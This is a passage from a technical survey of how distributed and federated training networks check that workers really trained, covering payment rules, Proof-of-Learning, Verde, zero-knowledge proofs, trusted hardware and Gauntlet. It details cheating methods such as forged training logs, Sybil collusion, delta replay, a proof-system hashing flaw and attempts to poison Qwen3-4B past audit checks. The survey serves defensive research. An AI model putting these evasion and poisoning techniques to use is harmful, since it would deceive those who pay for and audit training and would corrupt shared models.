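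*Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) addresses workers that lie about the kind of data they hold. The coordinator decides how many examples each worker must contribute and sets payments so that no worker gains by misdescribing its data. The coordinator must know what an example costs each worker, and the paper acknowledges in a footnote that enforcing the required contributions without seeing the raw data is a challenge. *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* (2026) also proves that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that no worker gains by lying if the others are honest, but only when the exchange can enforce the contributions it assigns.

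Clinton and colleagues address fabricated data directly, by comparing each worker's submission with everyone else's. In the simplest version, where each record is one number such as a patient's age, the comparison works like this:

1. The coordinator pools the other workers' records and draws one at random, say a patient aged 50.
2. It calculates what share of the other pooled patients are 50 or younger, say 60%.
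3. It makes the best possible prediction of that share from the worker's own submission.
4. The worker's penalty is the squared difference between the prediction and the true share.

The penalty is 0.0004 if the worker's data predicts 58% and 0.04 if invented data predicts 40%. The coordinator already makes the best use of whatever the worker submits, so changing the data can only make the prediction worse on average, while adding real data makes it better. With 10,000 records in the pool, an honest worker's average penalty is at most about 0.0025 if it submits 100 records and 0.00065 if it submits 400.

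To make that prediction, the coordinator needs a reasonable idea in advance of what the data might look like. Clinton and colleagues therefore add a simpler version without this requirement. In that version, honesty is only approximately the best choice, but the approximation improves with more data. In their simulations and tests on text and images, workers that padded their data with generated examples received larger penalties than honest workers did.

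Both versions assume that the other workers are honest, that everyone's data comes from the same source, and that the coordinator can see the submissions. The same-source assumption is a problem for hospitals, because a clinic with unusual patients would look like a fabricator. Requiring the coordinator to see the submissions rules out ordinary federated learning. The proof also covers only changes that a worker bases on its own data, so it doesn't apply to a worker that has seen and copied someone else's data.

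Witt and colleagues pay workers for agreeing with one another about whether each model parameter should increase or decrease, which requires neither raw data nor test data. Two workers earn a point if their updates have the same sign for a randomly chosen parameter. The coordinator then compares one worker's sign for one parameter with the other's sign for a different parameter, and deducts a point if they match. This deduction removes the reward for agreeing by chance, so a worker that submits a plus for every parameter earns nothing.

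Suppose that positive and negative signs are equally common and that honest training gets the right sign for 70% of the parameters. Two honest workers then agree on 58% of the parameters, compared with 50% by chance, and earn an average of 0.08 points per parameter. A worker that submits random signs earns 0 on average, and one that reverses its signs loses 0.08. When Witt and colleagues fine-tuned language models on general, financial, medical and programming tasks, free-riders likewise scored close to zero, and workers that reversed their signs had strongly negative scores. The method takes orders of magnitude less computation than estimating Shapley values.

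The method must assume that a worker can't get informative signs without training. Witt and colleagues model an idle worker as one that sends zeros or random values, but a delta replayer can send the signs of last round's average step. If those signs are still right for 75% of the parameters, the replayer agrees with honest workers 60% of the time and earns 0.10, more than honest workers earn from each other. That accuracy is plausible early in training, when the model keeps moving in the same direction and averaging has removed much of the noise in individual updates.

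Witt and colleagues prove that honest workers do best by staying honest as long as fewer than half of the workers cheat. A group that coordinates can still profit from cheating. Two Sybil identities that submit the same list of random signs always agree, so they earn 0.5 points per parameter whenever the coordinator pairs them with each other. If one party runs 20% of the identities and the pairs are random, each of its identities averages about 0.10 points without any training, while each honest worker averages about 0.064.

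## Proof-of-Learning: checking a training log by partial recomputation

Detectors and payment formulas judge a worker by its finished update. A coordinator can also ask the worker for a log of its training, rerun part of it and compare the results. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) turned this idea into a protocol. The owner of a stolen model could use it to prove that they had trained the model, and a party that spreads a training run over untrusted machines could use it to check their work.

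### What the worker logs

During training, the worker keeps a log with four parts:

- the model's weights at regular intervals, called checkpoints;
- the training examples used in each step, in order;
- a digital fingerprint of those examples, so that the worker can't substitute others later;
- the settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights.

The worker encrypts the log, signs it and publishes it with a time stamp. This prevents another party from copying the log and claiming to have made it first. A validator, meaning a party that checks workers' submissions, then does the following:

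1. It checks the starting weights. Fresh random weights follow a known distribution, and in one test an average of seven training steps made them fail a statistical check for it.
2. For each pass over the data, it measures how far the weights moved in every segment, the stretch between two checkpoints. It picks the few segments with the largest movement.
3. It loads the checkpoint at the start of each chosen segment and repeats the training with the logged examples and settings.
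4. It accepts the segment if its own result lies within a set distance, the tolerance, of the next logged checkpoint.

Jia and colleagues chose to check the largest movements to catch a simple forgery. A thief could train a new model briefly, append the stolen model to that log, and train a little more. The log would then contain many genuine steps and one false jump. In their experiments, the jump was about as large as the distance between two unrelated models, so a validator that checks the largest movement in each pass finds it. A validator that checked the same number of steps at random, 200 of 78,000, would find it one time in 390.

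### Why the validator needs a tolerance

Graphics processors add long lists of numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary, and rounding makes the sum depend on that order. A computer that keeps three significant digits gets 100 from 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 if it adds from left to right, and 101 if it adds the two small numbers first. Each training step starts from the rounded result of the previous one, so small differences grow.

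Jia and colleagues measured this growth on two image classifiers, ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, each trained for 200 passes of 390 steps. They expressed the error of a rerun as a fraction of the distance between two independently trained models. The error for ResNet-20 was 0.001 after a single step and 0.955 after the whole run, even with the same starting weights and the same examples in the same order. The rerun therefore ended almost as far from the original as an unrelated model. Software settings that make calculations more repeatable lowered the whole-run error to 0.569, but they slowed training considerably and reduced accuracy by more than a percentage point. Exact reruns need tighter control of the arithmetic than these settings provide.

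The validator therefore reruns short segments. Its tolerance must be larger than the biggest error in honest reruns and smaller than 1, and the right value depends on the hardware, model, data, settings and segment length. Jia and colleagues suggest calibrating it in advance and propose the average size of a few training steps as a rule of thumb. That seems too generous for very short segments, because with a checkpoint at every step it would accept many steps in which the model's weights didn't change at all.

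### What a check costs

Checkpoints take up storage, and fewer checkpoints mean longer segments to rerun. In Jia and colleagues' setup, a validator that checks one segment per pass faces this choice:

| Steps between checkpoints | Checkpoints stored per pass | Steps rerun in total | Share of the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 390 | 1 | 78,000 | 100% |
| 100 | about 4 | 20,000 | 26% |
| 12 | about 33 | 2,400 | 3% |
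| 1 | 390 | 200 | 0.3% |

Many developers already save one checkpoint per pass, so the first row needs no extra storage, but the validator would have to repeat the entire run.

The validator also needs the training data. With 100 steps between checkpoints, it reads about a quarter of the examples in each pass. The order of the examples changes from pass to pass, so after 200 passes the validator has read practically all of them.

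### The first forgeries

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a log would take at least as much computation as training, because running training backwards is no easier than running it forwards. They stated this as a conjecture, which they supported with experiments but did not prove.

Five months later, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) refuted it in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*. They started from a finished model and constructed a false history that led to it, using training images with alterations too small to see. Reruns reproduced the forged log more closely than they reproduced a genuine one.

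On CIFAR-10, the faster of the two working forgery methods passed with as few as 1,000 claimed steps, and it took less time than honest training up to about 6,000. If forging time grows in proportion to the number of steps, the fastest forgery that passed took about a sixth as long as the training. By the same estimate, it took about three eighths as long on CIFAR-100 and under 3% as long on ten classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Forging still took less time than training when the forger used the slowest of four graphics cards and the honest trainer used the fastest.

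These savings matter more in an ownership dispute than in paid training. A forged CIFAR-10 log has 6,000 steps and the honest one has 78,000, but the shorter log doesn't count against a thief because nobody agreed on a number of steps beforehand. In paid training, the coordinator sets the number of steps, and forging all 78,000 this way would take about 13 times as long as doing the training.

### Two weaknesses in principle

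Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found that Zhang and colleagues had underestimated how vulnerable proof-of-learning is to forgery. The earlier forgeries worked only with long segments and a loose tolerance, both of which the validator controls. When Fang and colleagues cut both to a tenth on CIFAR-100, the forgery failed. They then produced their own forgeries, which worked under the original settings.

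The less compute-intensive of these needs no training. By their count, it takes at most about one forward pass (running the model without updating it) per segment, while a training step takes as much computation as about three. With 100 steps per segment, forging a log therefore takes at most about one three-hundredth of the computation of honest training for a log of the same length.

One attack exploits the validator's fixed tolerance. Suppose a segment passes if the validator's rerun ends within 0.008 of the logged checkpoint. An honest segment moves the model by 0.05, and the rerun ends 0.004 from the checkpoint, so it passes. A forged segment claims a movement of only 0.003, and the rerun moves the model by 0.0001. The two results are unrelated, but they differ by only about 0.003, so the forged segment passes too. In Fang and colleagues' tests, these forgeries passed even when the validator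 checked every segment.

Fang and colleagues propose a tolerance that scales with the movement, so the error must be smaller than both the logged movement and the rerun's movement. The honest segment still passes because its error of 0.004 is well below the movement of 0.05, but the forged one fails because its error of 0.003 is far above the movement of 0.0001. The rule also limits how far the directions of the two movements can differ, and it stopped every attack known at the time. It might reject honest segments late in training, when honest steps can shrink towards the size of the hardware noise.

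The second weakness is that the validator checks the largest segments, and the worker can influence which those are because it produces the log. Jia and colleagues had already warned that a worker that knows how many segments the validator checks could do honest work on just those. Fang and colleagues confirmed this with a validator that checked the five largest segments in each of 200 passes. All 1,000 checks fell on genuine segments, and the rest of the log was fake.

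Fang and colleagues also looked for a way to build, with little computation, a log in which every step is genuine and which ends exactly at a stolen model, but they found none. In one test, they tried every example in the training set on a model from a different run, and none moved it closer to the stolen model. They could not prove that no such method exists, and concluded that a formal guarantee would need a better theory of how deep networks learn. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a 2024 survey, still listed a Proof-of-Learning that withstands deliberate forgery as unsolved.

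A worker hired for a training run has less freedom than these forgers, who also chose the training settings recorded in their logs. A coordinator can fix the learning rate, the order of the data and the number of steps in advance, and reject any log that departs from them.

### Choosing segments at random

Random checks catch forged segments with a probability that the worker can't influence, provided that the validator chooses after the worker has handed over the log. If a share $q$ of the segments is forged, and a rerun always exposes a forged segment, $m$ random checks catch at least one with probability

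$$1-(1-q)^m$$

If a worker forges 5% of its segments, each check has a 95% chance of landing on a genuine one. Twenty checks all miss with probability $0.95^{20} = 0.36$, so they catch the worker 64% of the time. Sixty checks catch it 95% of the time. These figures barely depend on the length of the log. In the CIFAR-10 run with 100 steps per segment, 60 checks would mean rerunning 6,000 steps, less than a third of the 20,000 needed to check the largest segment in every pass.

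The formula works because the validator is as likely to check a forged segment as any other. If the validator instead checks the largest segments, a worker can reduce the probability of detection to zero by keeping its forged segments small. Extra checks then help only once they outnumber the large genuine segments the worker has prepared.

Random checks often miss a splice, a single jump in the log that may replace almost all the training. If only one of 780 segments is false, 60 random checks find it 8% of the time. A validator can measure how far the weights move in every segment without retraining, so it can rerun the few segments with the largest movements and a random sample of the others. Neither method catches a forgery that fits within the tolerance, because such a segment passes even when the validator reruns it.

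### Testing whether the model remembers its data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed a test that takes less computation and that a validator can run on every segment. They mainly wanted to catch developers that lie to regulators about their training data, but the method also exposes workers that claim more training than they did.

Just after a language model trains on a text, it predicts that text slightly better than similar texts it hasn't seen, but the advantage fades. *FRIDA*'s canary tests rely on a related effect, but they use examples the coordinator planted. Choi and colleagues test the data the worker says it used, so the validator needs access to that data.

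For each segment, the validator samples the claimed texts and compares the model's improvement on them between the two checkpoints with its improvement on held-out texts. Suppose the model's average error falls from 3.50 to 3.46 on held-out texts and from 3.51 to 3.40 on the claimed texts. The error fell by 0.07 more on the claimed texts, which suggests that the model trained on them. If it instead fell by 0.04 on both, the checkpoint probably didn't come from that data.

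The same measurements give an upper limit on how much of a segment the worker skipped. The validator sets a cut-off so that the 10% of held-out texts that improved least fall below it. Texts the worker skipped behave like held-out texts, so about 10% of them should also fall below the cut-off. If only 2% of the claimed texts do, the worker can have skipped at most about a fifth of them. Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, sampling 1% of the data. The limit consistently separated honest segments from those in which the worker had skipped as little as 5% of the texts. A high limit doesn't prove cheating, so the validator should rerun the segment before penalizing anyone.

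To block forgeries that rely on tailored data, Choi and colleagues compute the random seed from a fingerprint of the entire dataset. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. Changing a single example changes both, so a forger can't design an example for a particular point in training. The seed and memory tests together take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training.

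The memory test doesn't reveal extra data that the worker trained on in secret. Rerunning part of the training can reveal it, but both checks miss small additions in a few segments. The fixed seed is unsuitable for reinforcement learning, because the model produces the data during training. The memory effect that the test measures gets stronger in larger models but seems to weaken near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

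### Repairs since 2024

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these repairs in a system for companies that pay an outside provider to adapt an existing model. The customer fixes the starting model, data, random seeds and settings. The provider trains the model, then publishes a fingerprint of its checkpoints on a blockchain. A random number generated only after publication determines which segments a committee will rerun.

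The committee compares gradients rather than weights. On the same batch of examples, it computes the gradient for its own result and for the provider's checkpoint, which shows how each parameter should change to fit those examples better. It then compares the full spread of differences between the two gradients with the spread that Su and colleagues measured in honest reruns on ten types of graphics processor, enlarged threefold for safety. The original protocol used a single overall distance, which can hide a large change to a few parameters.

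Su and colleagues tested four shortcuts: skipping a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, calculating at lower precision and altering the inputs. The check caught every tampered segment in a language model, a text classifier, an image classifier and an image generator. They also tried to steer models towards wrong answers as strongly as each checking method would allow. On Qwen3-4B, a language model, with 2,000 steps per segment, every attempt got past a check based on the distance between weights, and none got past *OVIG*. In a comparison on the same model, a version of Choi and colleagues' memory test let 86% through. These attacks were poisoning, not free-riding, and the memory test would more easily have spotted a worker that had skipped the training.

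Checking 5% of a million-step run added 14.3% to the computation. With a checkpoint every 2,000 steps, the provider stored 46 gibibytes, compared with about 91 tebibytes for a checkpoint at every step. Both storage figures are for training only one layer of the model. The deposit rose from about $493 at a 5% audit rate to $2,436 at 1%. Su and colleagues' condition for honesty adds the private gain from a successful deviation to the usual formula for audits and stakes, so a customer that can estimate a poisoner's gain can include it.

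Even a low rate of false rejections matters, because the provider loses its whole payment if a single checked segment fails. When Su and colleagues calibrated the check on mathematics problems and applied it to general instructions, it rejected 1.1% of honest segments. At that rate, a 5% audit, which checks 25 of the 500 segments, would fail about one honest provider in four if the errors are independent. Calibrating on the customer's own data should avoid most of this, since the enlarged limits produced no false rejections in the four shortcut tests. The audit can also miss partial cheating. If the provider forges 5% of the segments, 25 checks find at least one forged segment about 73% of the time.

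*OVIG* still requires an honest majority on the committee, and it gives the committee the training data.

Other researchers have proposed checks that do not rerun training. *PoLO* (2025) divides training into stages, and the model at the end of each stage must carry a hidden mark derived from the previous stage. The validator looks for the marks and checks the model's accuracy. This leaves no tolerance or choice of segments for a forger to exploit, but Su and colleagues point out that a provider could preserve such marks and still skip work. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) models a wide range of forgeries and derives a test to separate them from honest records. The test withstood attacks that had broken earlier schemes, though it is meant to settle who owns a model.

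*Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a separate program that runs alongside training and produces a public record anyone can check with little computation. The validator doesn't have to trust the trainer, only a series of hashing steps, which compute digital fingerprints. The design assumes that a cheating trainer controls the training script, data and memory but has only an ordinary user's access to the machine. In a permissionless network the worker usually owns the machine, so it may have more control than the design assumes.

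### Validators that skip the check

Validators who are paid to rerun training can free-ride too. If every worker is honest, every check ends in approval, so a validator can save the computation by approving without checking. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* uses this argument to prove that no payment rule can make honest checking a validator's best choice when all workers are honest.

Even a bonus for catching cheats motivates validators to check only if cheating is common enough. If rerunning one segment costs 0.6, and a validator earns 30 more for exposing a cheat than for reporting success, checking pays for itself only when at least one submission in 50 is dishonest. A stake large enough to deter almost all cheating would therefore also remove the validators' reason to check, and cheating would become profitable again. A coordinator could break this cycle by mixing in submissions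 it knows to be false, because a validator that approves one has plainly not done the check.

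## Exact reruns, cryptographic proofs and trusted hardware

Volunteer computing projects had to catch false results long before paid training networks existed. SETI@home, which used volunteers' home computers to search radio recordings for signals from other civilisations, had several machines analyse the same data and also sent out test data with known answers, according to Slashdot's *SETI's Anti-Cheating Strategy*. Anderson (2019), in *BOINC*, describes the software behind most such projects, which sends each job to two unrelated computers and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, it sends the job to more computers until enough results match. Volunteers earn only credit points, but BOINC has to guard against people who fake results to get them. A test for prime numbers gives the same answer most of the time, so a cheat could send that answer without calculating anything.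 Anderson's remedy is to make the program report extra output that depends on its intermediate calculations. Running every job twice cuts a project's capacity by at least half, so BOINC duplicates fewer jobs as a computer builds up a long record of correct results. That is riskier with paid workers, because one with a long record could stop doing the calculations and face few checks.

### Finding the first false operation

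Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, apply duplication to neural-network training. Two or more workers run the same training program. If their finished models differ, a referee works out which result is false, although it has far too little computing power to train the model. The coordinator itself can be the referee. A dispute goes like this:

1. The coordinator fixes the starting weights, the training data and the settings. Each worker trains, saves checkpoints along the way and returns a digital fingerprint of its finished model. If the fingerprints match, the coordinator accepts the result.
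2. If they differ, the workers send the fingerprints of their saved checkpoints, and the referee finds the last one on which they agree. The workers rerun the stretch after it, saving checkpoints more often. They repeat this until the stretch is a single training step.
3. The workers list fingerprints for every operation in that step, such as one matrix multiplication, with its inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operation on which the lists differ.
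4. If the workers disagree about what the operation is or what went into it, the referee checks the program or the earlier fingerprints. If only the outputs differ, it fetches the inputs and reruns that one operation.

The simplest way to search is by halving, which Canetti, Riva and Rothblum proposed for ordinary programs in 2013. Suppose a run has 100,000 steps. The referee compares the workers' fingerprints at step 50,000. If they match, the runs first differ in the second half, and if not, in the first. Each comparison halves the range, so 17 are enough, because $2^{17}$ is 131,072. If each step contains 10,000 operations, another 14 comparisons within the disputed step find the one operation to rerun, out of a billion in the whole run.

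Halving can make a worker repeat the whole run, though. A worker that saved no checkpoints has to rerun 50,000 steps to reach the first midpoint, then 25,000, and so on. In Verde, the workers therefore save a batch of checkpoints and send all the fingerprints at once. With batches of 20, the referee narrows 100,000 steps down to one in four rounds, and the workers rerun less than 6% of the training. With batches of 100, it takes three rounds and the workers rerun about 1%. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the saved weights take up a few hundred gigabytes with batches of 20 and a few terabytes with batches of 100.

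Verde needs only one honest worker, however many others cheat, because the referee always accepts the honest result. But Verde uses the referee only when results differ, so two Sybil identities that submit the same invented model would pass. Two idle workers that independently return the starting model unchanged might also pass, unless the coordinator checks for that. An idle worker could also copy an honest worker's fingerprint, which the coordinator can prevent by having all workers lock in their answers before it reveals any. Arun and colleagues say that the system needs many workers who are unlikely to collude or to depend on the same data centre.

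### Making different GPUs agree to the last bit

Changing one bit of a model changes its whole fingerprint, so the referee can't allow a tolerance as Proof-of-Learning does. Rounding differences between graphics processors would make honest workers disagree, and the referee would rule against one of them. BOINC avoids this problem by sending both copies of a job that is sensitive to rounding to computers of the same type. In a network with mixed hardware, that would leave fewer workers eligible to check each job.

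RepOps, the software library that Arun and colleagues built for Verde, instead fixes the order of the additions, so that the rounding comes out the same on every machine. Each entry in a matrix product is a sum of many smaller products. The processor can calculate different entries in any order or at the same time, but RepOps makes it add up the terms within each entry one after another, in the same sequence on every machine. This leaves some of the processor idle, especially when the matrices are small. Arun and colleagues measured how much longer training took than with the standard software:

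| Task | T4 (16 GB) | A100 (40 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Training DistilBERT, 66 million parameters | +258% | +312% |
| Training Llama, 1 billion parameters | +374% | +67% |

Two workers that each train the Llama model therefore use about 3.3 times as much computation as one worker with standard software on an A100, and about 9.5 times as much on the older T4. RepOps also worked only on a single processor at 32-bit precision. Large models train on many processors at once, usually at lower precision, and many chips don't follow a common standard for 16-bit arithmetic.

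*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes another way to make reruns match. The worker calculates with extra digits and then rounds. Results can still differ after rounding. If one processor gets 1.00499 and another 1.00501, rounding to three digits gives 1.00 and 1.01. The worker therefore logs which way it rounded such borderline numbers, and the auditor rounds them the same way. According to Arun and colleagues, this adds 20% to 40% to the training time of GPT-2, the log takes 18 megabytes per step, and the method fails if a hardware difference ever exceeds the extra digits.

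Exact matching also removes the false accusations that limit random audits, except those caused by hardware faults. A coordinator that duplicates a random sample of jobs can therefore raise the stake as far as workers will tolerate. With the first section's reward of 10 and training cost of 6, a stake of 590 would cut the required audit rate to 1%. If the second worker hasn't seen the first one's result, it also can't approve that result without training, as a lazy validator can.

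All this requires the workers being compared to follow the same recipe. Verde can't compare workers that chose different learning rates, batch sizes or data, so a network that wants workers to compete by finding better recipes has to judge their updates in some other way. *OPFL* (2026) brings audits by replay to federated learning. Each worker commits to its private inputs and its update before it learns whether it will be audited. But whoever replays a worker's training still has to use its data, even if the worker is a hospital.

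### Proving that training happened

A zero-knowledge proof of training lets a validator check a worker's training without seeing its data. The worker first publishes a commitment to its dataset and another to its model. Each is a short fingerprint that fixes the contents without revealing them. The worker then proves that it got the model by running the agreed training procedure on that dataset, and the validator learns nothing else about either. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents Kaizen, a system that does this for networks trained by gradient descent. After every step, the worker extends the proof to cover the whole run so far. The proof is 1.36 megabytes and takes 103 milliseconds to check, however long the run.

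Most of the work in training is matrix multiplication, and each entry of a matrix product is a sum. Many of these systems prove sums with a protocol called sumcheck. Suppose a worker claims that the numbers 3, 1, 4 and 2 add up to 10. It describes them with the function $f(x,y) = 3 + x - 2y$, which gives the four numbers when $x$ and $y$ are each 0 or 1. The check then takes two rounds:

1. The worker adds up over $y$ and sends the resulting line, $4 + 2x$. The validator checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 4 and 6, add up to 10. It then picks a random $x$, say 5, where the line gives 14.
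2. The worker sends the line for $x = 5$, which is $8 - 2y$. The validator checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 8 and 6, add up to 14. It picks a random $y$, say 3, where the line gives 2.

Finally, the validator has the worker reveal $f(5,3)$ from its commitment and checks that it is 2. A worker that claims a total of 11 has to send a false first line, such as $4 + 3x$. This gives 19 at $x = 5$ instead of 14, so the worker needs a false second line to support it, and the last check fails. The validator misses the false claim only if a random pick is the one point where a false line crosses the true one. Real proofs use whole numbers modulo a very large prime, so this practically never happens. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds. For functions that aren't sums, such as exponentials, the worker proves that every input-output pair it used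 appears in a public table.

Producing a proof that the validator can check easily takes the worker a lot of computation. The worker has to convert the model's arithmetic into these whole numbers, which can be 256 bits wide, and account for every intermediate value. Abbaszadeh and colleagues first reported 22 minutes to prove a single step of VGG-11, an image classifier, and later papers reported about 15 minutes. At 15 minutes a step, a run of 78,000 steps, as long as Jia and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run, would take more than two years to prove.

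Later systems prove training faster or for larger models. *SUMMER* (Li and Fan, 2025) proves the training of a recurrent network that processes text one character at a time. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) and *VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) handle low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adapts a finished language model by training small added matrices while the original weights stay fixed. An older system, *zkDL* (2023), remains the fastest per step on a small network.

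| Source | Network | Time to prove one step |
|---|---|---|
| *zkDL* | 8 layers, 10 million parameters, 64 examples per step | under 1 second |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | VGG-11, 10 million parameters, 16 examples | 22 minutes, later about 15 |
| Li and Fan | recurrent network, 12 million parameters | 70 seconds |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | LoRA, inputs of 2,048 tokens | 17 to 31 seconds |
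| Liao and colleagues | LoRA, 3 to 13 billion parameters, 1 example | 122 to 249 seconds |

Liao and colleagues hold the 2026 record for model size, with a proof of one training step on a 13-billion-parameter model. Proving 1,000 such steps, with one training example each, would take almost three days. Nobody in this table proved the training of a large language model from scratch, which changes every weight.

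How much slower proving is than training depends on how fast the ordinary training step runs. Liao and colleagues describe the gap as about three orders of magnitude, but their figures for the 3-billion-parameter model, 122 seconds for proving and 0.89 for training, give a factor of only about 140. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), which shares an author with VeriLoRA, reports a rerun of VeriLoRA on a 7-billion-parameter model. Proving took 5,000 times as long as an ordinary step with short inputs and 11,100 times as long with inputs of 2,048 tokens. These ratios are higher because the ordinary step ran much faster, at roughly 0.02 seconds for the longest inputs, where Liao and colleagues had measured 1.12 seconds for a model of the same size. The proving times, 38 to 253 seconds, were not unusually long.

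### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof of training shows that the worker did the calculation on the data it committed to, but not that the data is real. A hospital could commit to 10,000 invented scans and produce a valid proof that it trained on them. The proof therefore doesn't stop a worker from overstating its dataset, though the worker still has to do the training. A worker might also resubmit an old proof. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) prevents this kind of replay by tying each proof to its session and round, but its proofs cover the size and averaging of the updates, not the training itself.

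Some researchers avoid the computation needed to prove every training step by proving something about the finished model. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, have the trainer commit to its model before an auditor picks the test texts. The trainer then proves the model's score on those texts. The computation this takes doesn't depend on the length of training. For the operations their prototype covers, proving took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion.

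A proof that a model scores well suits an auditor who wants to know whether the model is as good as its owner claims. It does little against free-riding, because a worker that returned the global model unchanged could truthfully prove that it scores well. Liang and colleagues also allow the trainer to prove an improvement over an earlier model. That would expose the unchanged copy but could miss a delta replay, which often does improve the model.

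### Proof systems that accepted false claims

Forging a valid proof should be practically impossible, but this depends on the software that checks it. *Unfaithful Claims* (March 2026), by the security firm OtterSec, describes one flaw that let an attacker prove false statements in six general-purpose proof systems: Jolt, Nexus, Cairo-M, Ceno, Expander and Binius64.

In the sumcheck example, the validator picked 5 and 3 at random. Usually, though, a worker produces the whole proof alone and gets these numbers by hashing everything it has sent so far, so it can't know them before it has fixed its messages. In the six systems, the hash left out some values the validator relied on. Suppose it leaves out the claimed total. Many systems save space by sending only each line's value at 0, and the validator works out the rest from the total.

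A cheat sends 4 and 11 as these two values and hashes them, which gives, say, 5 and 3. It then uses simple algebra to find the total that makes every check succeed, which is 11. The first line becomes $4 + 3x$, which equals 19 at $x = 5$. The second becomes $11 - 3y$, which equals 2 at $y = 3$. This matches the true value of $f(5,3)$, so the validator accepts 11 as the sum of 3, 1, 4 and 2, when the correct sum is 10.

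The fix is to hash the missing values too, which took one or two lines of code in each system. Developers fixed four of the six systems within about a week of OtterSec's report, Expander after about three months, and Ceno after about four, on 5 March 2026.

None of the six is in the table of training systems, but any of those systems can have similar gaps. Xia and colleagues tested a refactored public release of zkLLM, which proves that a language model produced a given output, and found that the code did not tie the proof to the values of the model's weights. They could flip weights and the proof still passed. Such a flaw might go unnoticed for a long time in a network that pays on proof alone, because a forged proof passes the same checks as a real one.

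### What a hardware attestation shows

A trusted execution environment is an area of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine, so even the operating system can't read or alter the program's data. The processor can also attest to what it is running. At launch, it measures the software and signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. In *Private Computation Space* (2026), the measurement covers the virtual machine, its kernel, its boot configuration and the program. A coordinator checks the signature and compares the measurement with that of the program it approved. On Nvidia's systems, the coordinator checks one report from the main processor and another from the GPU, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes.

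A valid attestation shows that the approved program started on a genuine chip, but not how many training steps it ran or whether it finished, so the program has to record that itself. If the program counts its steps and signs each update together with the round number, a worker can't substitute a replayed update without invalidating the signature. The program still can't distinguish a real patient's scan from an invented one, so the worker can feed it any data.

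Attested training needs far less computation than a zero-knowledge proof, but it still adds overhead. *A performance analysis of VM-based Trusted Execution Environments for Confidential Federated Learning* (2025) lists heavy overhead and a lack of GPU support among the drawbacks of such environments. Some newer Nvidia GPUs can be part of the protected area, but older ones can't. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) therefore keeps only the model, the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) and the random numbers in the protected area. An ordinary GPU does the heavy calculations, and the protected program recomputes a random sample of them. Xia and colleagues cite a similar design for fine-tuning, in which the worker commits to intermediate results and trusted hardware recomputes a sample of them. This design made training 11% to 36% slower.

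A bigger problem is that the worker controls the machine. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail, which reads the encrypted traffic between a processor and its memory using a device placed between them. SecurityWeek reported that it works against the latest trusted environments from Intel and AMD. It also breaks Nvidia's GPU attestation, which relies on those environments. Intel (2025) responded that it still considers physical attacks of this type out of scope.

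A hospital in a consortium, bound by contract and known to its partners, is unlikely to attach a probe to its own server to avoid a few hours of training. In a permissionless network, any worker may own its machine and be able to physically tamper with it undisturbed. Requiring workers to rent protected machines from a large cloud company would keep them away from the hardware, but the coordinator would need separate evidence of where each machine is, because the measurement covers only its software.

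## Gauntlet: payment for measured improvement in the model

Gauntlet lets workers choose their own training recipe and measures how much each worker's update improves the model, whereas Verde needs every worker to follow the same recipe. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) describe the scheme in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, along with its first use, a permissionless run that trained Templar-1B, a language model with 1.2 billion parameters. The run took place on Bittensor, a blockchain network made up of subnets, each with its own task and rule for paying workers in tokens.

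Each worker trains on public web text, compresses its update and uploads it to its own cloud storage. Validators ignore files uploaded outside a short window at the end of the round. The worker also posts its storage's read key on the blockchain, because all workers need the selected updates to compute the next global model. They average these updates and keep only the sign of the result, so every parameter moves up or down by exactly the learning rate.

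Because storage is open, a worker can read an early upload and post it as its own before the window closes. One party can also upload the same update under several Sybil identities. Lidin and colleagues designed Gauntlet's scoring with both in mind.

### The loss score and the rating

To score an update $\Delta$, a validator measures the global model's error $L$ on a random sample of text $D$, applies a small step in the direction of the update, and measures the error again:

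$$\text{LossScore}(\Delta, D) = L(\theta_t, D) - L(\theta_t - \beta\Delta, D)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the global model and $\beta$ is the step size, which is smaller than the learning rate because a single worker's update is noisier than the average of many.

Suppose the error is 3.500 before the step. Worker A's update lowers it to 3.494, so A scores 0.006. B's lowers it to 3.497, so B scores 0.003. C submits random numbers, which raise the error to 3.501, so C scores −0.001. A round later, on different text, A and B might score 0.002 and 0.001. Scores vary greatly from round to round, but Lidin and colleagues found that the workers' ranking was more stable and that workers that processed more data ranked higher.

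Validators therefore use only the order of the loss scores. Each round, they choose a few workers at random and treat their scores as the result of a match. OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games, turns these results into a rating for each worker, similar to a chess rating. The rating carries over from round to round, so a validator doesn't need to score every worker every time. Scoring also takes much less computation than Shapley values, because the validator measures the model's error at most four times per worker.

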